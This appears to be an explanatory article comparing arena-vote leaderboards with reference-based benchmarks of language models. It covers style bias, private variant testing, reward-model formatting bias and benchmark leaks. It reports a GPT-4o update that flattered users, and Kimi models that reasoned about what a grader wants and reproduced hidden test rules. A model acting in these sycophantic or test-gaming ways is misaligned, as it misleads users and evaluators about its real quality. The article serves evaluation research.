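These spreads are invented. Voters behave the same way in every row, and only the selection of models changes. A leaderboard that ranges from tiny models to the best ones can therefore closely match an accuracy ranking overall, even when the two rankings disagree on the order of nearly a third of the pairs of top models.

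### Working it with real estimates

The choice model that Fradkin and colleagues fitted to Arena votes supplies actual weights for individual responses. For an average user and prompt, scoring 7 instead of 10 for accuracy costs 0.29 logits, one standard deviation of extra length adds 0.39, and a table adds 0.16. The longer response with the table therefore leads a perfect one by

−0.29 + 0.39 + 0.16 = 0.26 logits

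and should win about 56% of the votes that pick one of the two. The same calculation for other accuracy scores shows where style stops being enough:

| Accuracy of the longer response with a table | Lead over a perfect response (logits) | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | +0.42 | 60% |
| 7 | +0.26 | 56% |
| 5 | +0.05 | 51% |
| 4 | −0.21 | 45% |
| 3 | −0.75 | 32% |
| 2 | −1.35 | 21% |

This much style can make up for a mediocre answer but not for a bad one. A larger difference in length can make up for more. In the p-value example, answer B is about ten times as long as answer A, a difference of roughly two standard deviations. If the effect of length keeps growing at the same rate, that difference adds about 0.8 logits, enough to offset an accuracy score as low as 4.

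These figures describe an average user. Tastes vary so much, especially for tables, that about 38% of users would still value the perfect response more than the longer one that scored 7. This share follows from the spread of tastes that Fradkin and colleagues estimate and assumes, as their model does, that a user's tastes for length, tables and accuracy are independent.

### Single votes and averages

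Individual votes often go against the better model even when the ranking is right. A model that trails another by 100 rating points still wins 36% of the battles between them that don't end in a tie. But it has a negligible chance of being ahead after 1,000 such battles.

A vote for the weaker model is not necessarily a mistake. In Fradkin and colleagues' data, only 9% of the variance in judged accuracy lies between models, and the rest lies between responses from the same model. The weaker model will therefore often give the more accurate response. Style also varies between a model's responses. For example, only some may include a table. Averaging over many battles cancels most of this variation.

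Averaging doesn't cancel a model's consistent habits. Suppose K's responses are slightly more accurate on average, which is worth 0.1 logits, but L's are consistently about 1.7 times as long. That extra length is half a standard deviation and adds about 0.2 logits, so L leads by roughly 0.1 logits, or 17 rating points. Averaging therefore keeps models that differ greatly in quality in the right order, but it can leave nearly equal models in the wrong order indefinitely.

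*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) shows how a ranking can hide disagreement about single items. It uses 10,461 comparisons between outputs from six models, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. In 2,885 of these comparisons, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. Crowdworkers and experts picked opposite winners in 9.2% of those 2,885, yet their votes produced identical rankings of the six models.

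Jha points out that this was partly luck. Switching from one group to the other moved each model's win rate by about two percentage points, and two of the models were only 0.8 points apart. Jha resampled the data and estimated a 28% chance that at least one of the six models would change rank. With ten models spread evenly over the same range, the chance rises to 86%, and with twenty it is above 99.9%. This extrapolation assumes that the shifts are independent and normally distributed, and six models are too few to confirm that.

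Jha also calculates that two models less than 4.3 percentage points apart in win rate (about 30 rating points) have at least a 5% chance of swapping places when the group of voters changes. The first fifteen models on Arena's November 2026 leaderboard were within 34 points of each other, so if Arena's visitors differ from experts as much as these crowdworkers did, expert votes could change much of their order.

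### Other causes of disagreement

Style is only one reason why the two rankings may differ. When they do, the reference-based ranking is not always the one to trust.

| Cause | Ranking affected | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Style favours the weaker model | Votes | Change the presentation and keep the content fixed |
| Voters miss errors | Votes | Have experts judge the same pairs with verified answers |
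| Groups of voters want different things | Votes | Compare the groups on the same outputs |
| A good answer differs from the reference | Reference | Have experts judge correctness without the reference |
| The reference is wrong or reflects one opinion | Reference | Have other experts answer the question independently |
| The questions differ | Neither is wrong | Apply both methods to the same outputs |
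| Some models decline to answer | Either | Report refusals separately |
| Models are nearly equal | Either | Publish confidence intervals |

**Valid answers unlike the reference.** A good answer can score low on fidelity because it differs from the reference. This hardly arises on GSM8K, where the reference is a number, but it is much more serious with references of several hundred words, such as those in the ten-model fidelity study. Suppose an output's fidelity score is q + e, where q is its quality and e is the part of the match unrelated to quality. If K's outputs are better than L's by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the references happen to take L's approach and add 0.10 to L's score, L will rank first on fidelity. Voters who ignored style completely would correctly put K first.

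**Some reference answers reflect only one opinion.** Some questions seem to have a correct answer but don't. For *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) collected judgments from 2,046 people on 4,407 statements. Nearly half of those who rated the statement "Eighty percent of success is showing up" disagreed with it. They also cite audits of common-sense benchmarks in which new annotators contradicted up to a quarter of the official answers. A model could lose points on such a benchmark merely because its answer differs from the designer's opinion.

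One measure of common sense scores models on whether they agree with the majority and can predict the majority's view, so it doesn't depend on a single author's opinion. Among 24 models, this score's correlation with Arena ratings was 0.22 (95% confidence interval −0.21 to 0.57). GPT-4 was about 90 Arena points ahead of GPT-3.5, but their common-sense scores were 78.4% and 76.8%. Even a reference based on thousands of people's views may not predict Arena votes, because Arena's visitors mostly ask for things other than common-sense judgments.

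Benchmarks with known answers ask different questions, and their rankings also disagree with one another. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of the 17 benchmarks it compares, and 0.68 between pairs from different categories. These figures are a better standard than a perfect 1 for judging how well an arena's ranking matches a benchmark's. Zilinskas and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 between compar:IA's unadjusted ranking and GPQA Diamond, about as high as between two typical benchmarks. Compar:IA's correlation with Arena's overall ranking, which also comes from votes, was only slightly higher at 0.79.

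Agreement was lower for two coding benchmarks, SciCode (0.41) and Aider Polyglot (0.38). These figures cover only ten to twelve models, but a difference in questions would help explain them, since only about 7% of compar:IA's battles were coding requests by a rough keyword count. *MixEval* (2024) supports this explanation. It selected benchmark questions that resembled real user queries, and its scores correlated with Arena ratings about 10% more strongly than the best existing benchmark's. It still scored responses against known answers, so choosing more typical questions was enough to bring the two kinds of ranking closer.

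Feuer and colleagues found that topic affected rankings less. When they replaced Arena-Hard-Auto's questions with ones from online forums such as AskHistorians, the LLM judge's ranking barely changed. A judge that responds mainly to style may rank models in much the same order whatever the questions are about.

A reported reversal can be weak evidence when it covers only a few models. *DR-Arena* (2026), an automated test for AI systems that research questions on the web, reports that two fixed research benchmarks correlated negatively with human votes on Search Arena. But its own comparison with those votes covers only six models, and two unrelated rankings of six models would correlate negatively about half the time.

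Even when no voter is mistaken, the two rankings can disagree because users want different things from a response, and a benchmark does not measure most of those things. Fradkin and colleagues simulated a service that picks the response each user would like best from ten models. The models it chose had an average score of 63 on a benchmark index, compared with 70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single choice for the average user. Users still preferred the personalised choice 65% of the time.

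A model that declines to answer when unsure can rank first or last depending on the scoring rule. Suppose model K attempts 50 of 100 questions and gets 40 right, while model L attempts all 100 and gets 55 right. K leads 80% to 55% if only attempted questions count, but L leads 55% to 40% if all questions count.

How refusals are graded has a large effect on SimpleQA, where Claude models declined to answer between 36% and 62% of the questions. Remeli and Hardt ranked models by their accuracy on only the questions they attempted. When phi-4 graded the answers directly, it marked 77% of the refusals as incorrect, which lowered the more cautious models in its ranking. That ranking had a τ of −0.48 with the accuracy ranking, so it put about three quarters of the pairs of models in the opposite order. This was the most complete reversal in the study, and length and formatting had little to do with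 it.

For the pairwise comparisons, the researchers removed every pair that contained a refusal, which left about 10,000 of the 27,500 possible pairs. Their SimpleQA result therefore doesn't show whether a judge would choose an honest "I don't know" over a confident mistake.

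## What happens when developers train for either score

A high place on a well-known leaderboard can bring a developer customers and investment, so developers have a reason to train models for the score itself. Raising scores is expensive, but as Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, the field has a much clearer idea of how to do it than of how to create meaningful benchmarks.

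Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. Human votes track quality as long as the easiest way to win them is to give better answers, and matches with an answer key track ability if models have to work out the answers.

An arena rating can become a weaker measure of quality even when developers only use it to choose among variants of a model. Suppose a developer makes ten variants, and each one's rating is the sum of its quality and the appeal of its style. Quality has a standard deviation of 10 rating points, style has one of 20, and the two are unrelated. The ratings then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 20²), or about 22 points, and the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations, or 34 points, above the mean. Quality accounts for a fifth of the variance (100/500), so it supplies only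 about 7 of those 34 points. The chosen variant is probably a little better than the others, but most of its lead comes from style.

Training can go much further than selection, because it keeps changing the model in whatever direction raises the score most easily.

### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Willison noted in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that it was not the model Meta had released. When Arena added the released model, it ranked 32nd (The Decoder, 2025).

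Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, in which it gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena added that it was updating its policies to prevent such confusion. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

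The two versions presumably share the same underlying model, so most of the 30-place difference probably comes from how Meta tuned the experimental version for conversation. Style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, lowered that version only from second to fifth, so these seem to explain only part of its advantage. The adjustment did not yet cover tone or emoji.

Anyone who chose Maverick because it ranked second got a different version, which voters liked less. Ranks can exaggerate the difference, since many models had nearly equal scores. Voters may also have had good reasons to prefer the chattier version that ranked second.

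### Private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined how common such testing was, using combined data on 2 million battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. The researchers counted 27 private Meta variants on Arena in the month before the Llama 4 release, and ten from Google between January and March. Developers could see how each variant did, but Arena published scores only for the models that developers released. The paper discloses that some of the researchers work at Cohere, which also submits models to Arena.

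The researchers submitted one small model twice under different names to see how much a second attempt could help. The identical copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the identical copies' scores are within each other's margins of error. It also objects to a simulation in which private testing added as much as 100 points, because the gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants differ. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent results for this simulation, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from twenty in another. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says this gain shrinks to zero as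 new votes arrive.

That estimate is close to what luck alone would produce. After 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of 5 or 6 points, so the highest-rated of 50 identical models would be rated about 12 to 14 points too high. New votes correct this error, but they don't remove real differences in popularity. If 27 variants differ in true popularity with a standard deviation of 20 points, the most popular one is about 40 points above the average.

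LMArena considers private testing an advantage because it helps developers find their best models. That is true if voters favour the variants with better answers, but if they favour a more appealing style, private testing lets a developer select for style.

When a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the platform promised to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. The new votes reduce the effect of luck, but developers can still use the tests to find a style that voters prefer. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison also asked for the number of variants each developer had tested and the scores of those it didn't release. Readers could then judge how much selection lay behind a rating.

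### Access to Arena's data

Developers also receive data from the battles their models take part in. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) together received 29.7%. LMArena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% of the battles. The paper counts fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%, and including them brings its total for open models to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

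Past Arena prompts help predict future ones. Of the prompts that Singh and colleagues received from Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To measure how much training on such data helps, they trained the same small model on three mixtures of examples. They tested each version on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4o compared the version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

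| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the knowledge score fell slightly. LMArena rightly objects that Arena-Hard doesn't use human votes, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on Arena itself. Some of the gain may also come from real skill at the kinds of requests Arena's visitors make, which MMLU doesn't test. But the experiment shows that a preference score can rise a lot without any gain in knowledge.

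### How a mild taste becomes a habit

Developers usually train on preferences indirectly. They first train a reward model, like those Arena uses to predict votes, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested how little data it takes to make a reward model score formatted responses higher.

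Researchers removed every example with bold text or lists from the answer pairs used to train a reward model. They then added a small number of pairs that differed only in formatting, with the formatted answer always labelled as better. They tested the reward model on 200 new pairs for each type of formatting.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Prefers the version with bold text | Prefers the version with a list |
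|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Adding pairs that differed only in formatting raised the preference for lists from 51% to 71.5%, even though they made up only about one in 700 pairs. That single difference made their signal unusually clear. In real votes, content varies too and people disagree about formatting, so the same number of votes would probably have a weaker effect.

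The researchers then used these reward models to train language models. In the simplest version, a form of preference optimisation, a model wrote five answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best and worst, and training made answers like the best one more likely. Llama 3 8B already used a lot of bold text and lists, and it used more after training with any of the reward models, even the one trained without formatted examples. When another model was trained over several rounds, writing new answers for the reward model to score each time, bold text and lists became even more common.

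Developers can reduce this bias without discarding all formatted examples. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model with one score for quality and another for formatting. Its preference for bold text fell from 89% to 50.5% and its preference for lists from 92.5% to 53%, while its accuracy on a standard test changed little. Deleting every pair with a formatted answer also removed the bias, but it discarded 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate.

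### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

Preference data can also teach a model to agree with its users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. So the ratings were probably one cause among several.

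OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong.

The trial with users was a poor safeguard because it relied on much the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal. If training for approval makes a model more agreeable, the change will look like an improvement on a test that measures approval. Arena votes have the same weakness, although a voter who sees a franker answer can at least compare it with the flattering one.

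### Leaked test answers

Reference-based scores have a different weakness. A model that saw the questions and answers during training can repeat the answers without being able to work them out. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured this effect by deliberately adding benchmarks to the training data. One copy of a small Qwen model trained on 15,000 clean examples and averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. Another trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of the benchmarks and averaged 53.3%. A third reached 61.2% after training on 1.2 million clean examples.

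*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) documents benchmark leaks in published models. The researchers gave four base models (models not yet trained for conversation) a few solved examples and a question from a benchmark, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Some then wrote out other questions from the same benchmark, with the correct answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the reference answer, and none of it was in the prompt.

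Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, along with their reference solutions. In one case it copied the misspelling "examble". It also reproduced 80% of GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked question as wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Leaked questions marked wrong |
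|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. The adjusted score understates its ability, though, because it could probably have solved many of the leaked questions without having seen them. Its GSM8K score drops from 91% to 17%, which is surely too low. The strict matching rule can also err in the model's favour, because it misses questions memorised only in part or in different wording. The results show that ERNIE's lead can't be trusted, but they don't show where it would rank on a fresh test.

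Long reference answers to open-ended questions can also end up in training data. If Aledhari and colleagues publish their questions and references as planned, future models may train on them.

### Learning what the grader wants

A developer can also raise a reference-based score without any leak, by training a model to answer in the format the grader accepts. In April 2025, the testing firm Artificial Analysis began accepting multiple-choice answers worded as "The best answer is A". The Decoder reports that this raised the overall score of Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model in the same family as Maverick, from 36 to 43. Only the grading had changed, so training Scout to use a wording that was already accepted could have had the same effect.

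*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses "benchmaxxing" to mean training that targets a benchmark without using its test questions. One way to look for it is to change familiar tasks slightly. On 89 coding tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0% when the requirements or starting code changed, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the drop may be because the changed tasks are harder, so it would help to test programmers who had never seen either set on both.

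Kimi K3.1 Pro also seemed to reproduce rules that appeared only in hidden tests, which looks more like the result of a leak than of good guessing. One task asked for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale without specifying vocal ranges. When the researchers prompted the model to list its instructions, it gave the four ranges that the hidden test checks. An automated judge found possible cases of this kind in 9 of 63 tasks while the model was working normally, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

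In LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, a benchmark developer reports that Kimi K3 spent much of its reasoning on what a "grader" might look for or a reference solution might contain, even when there was no grader.

Guessing what the grader will accept helps a model most when the answer key is flawed. SWE-bench Verified gives models real bugs to fix in open-source software and runs tests on the results. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended abandoning it. All the frontier models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. OpenAI also audited 27.6% of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that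 fixed every bug properly could therefore score as low as 84% and be outscored by one that remembered which solutions pass the tests.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Frontier models' pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Their coding ability improved quickly over this period, but the pass rate alone can't show how much of the rise came from that improvement.

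### Training on reference answers

Reference answers can also serve as training material, which is legitimate as long as they don't come from the test. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3 write reference answers to 60,000 requests, at a total cost of about $40. They then trained a small Llama model and a small Qwen model either to imitate these answers or, through preference optimisation, to score well with a reward model, and compared the results.

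| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| Preference optimisation | 49.2 | 40.4 | 32.6 | 58.6 |
| Imitating references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Imitation, then preference optimisation guided by references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

Imitating references worked better than preference optimisation in three of the four comparisons. Both Arena-Hard differences are within the margin of error, so the evidence comes mainly from AlpacaEval. Combining the two approaches worked much better than either alone. In the last row, each model rated its own outputs with the reference to compare against, and training favoured the outputs it rated highest.

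The study didn't measure whether training on references makes models more accurate. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard both have an LLM judge compare each output with one from GPT-4, so both scores reflect preference. The references came from DeepSeek-V3, which does very well on these same benchmarks, rather than from experts. The small models may have learned better content from it, a style that LLM judges like, or both.

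A further test suggests that it matters a great deal who writes the references. When the weaker GPT-4o mini wrote them, imitation raised Llama's AlpacaEval score only from 25.0 to 28.7, below the 49.2 from preference optimisation. To find out how training on references affects correctness, researchers would need to train models on expert-verified answers, then have other experts mark the models' outputs on new questions.

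### When the two scores move apart

Over-optimising for votes affects the two scores differently from over-optimising for references. A more appealing style raises a model's arena rating but doesn't improve its match with an answer key, as in the experiment with Arena data. Memorised answers raise the benchmark score but should hardly affect votes, because few visitors ask the exact questions in a benchmark. No study appears to have tested the effect of memorisation on votes by leaking answers to a model and then collecting votes on it.

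| Change from one version to the next | Arena rating | Reference-based score |
|---|---|---|
| Better answers | Rises | Rises |
| More appealing style only | Rises | Stays about the same |
| Memorised answers only | Stays about the same | Rises |
| More appealing style and memorised answers | Rises | Rises |

If one score keeps rising from version to version while the other stays flat, readers can reasonably suspect over-optimisation for the rising score. Over-optimisation also makes the two rankings more likely to place a pair of models in opposite orders, because style or memorised answers can then outweigh a difference in quality.

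A widening gap can have innocent explanations, however. A model may have improved at something that only one method measures, such as explaining ideas clearly or solving harder mathematics than most visitors ask about. The gap can also widen because a benchmark score has a maximum, while an arena rating can keep rising. The absence of a gap proves little, because a developer who trains hard for both scores can raise them together without improving the answers, as in the last row of the table.

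New questions are the best way to distinguish these cases on the reference side. A model that has really improved should do about as well on equally difficult questions that experts wrote after its training ended and kept private. For votes, an evaluator could repeat the comparison with both versions' answers in the same plain style and see how much of the new version's lead remains.
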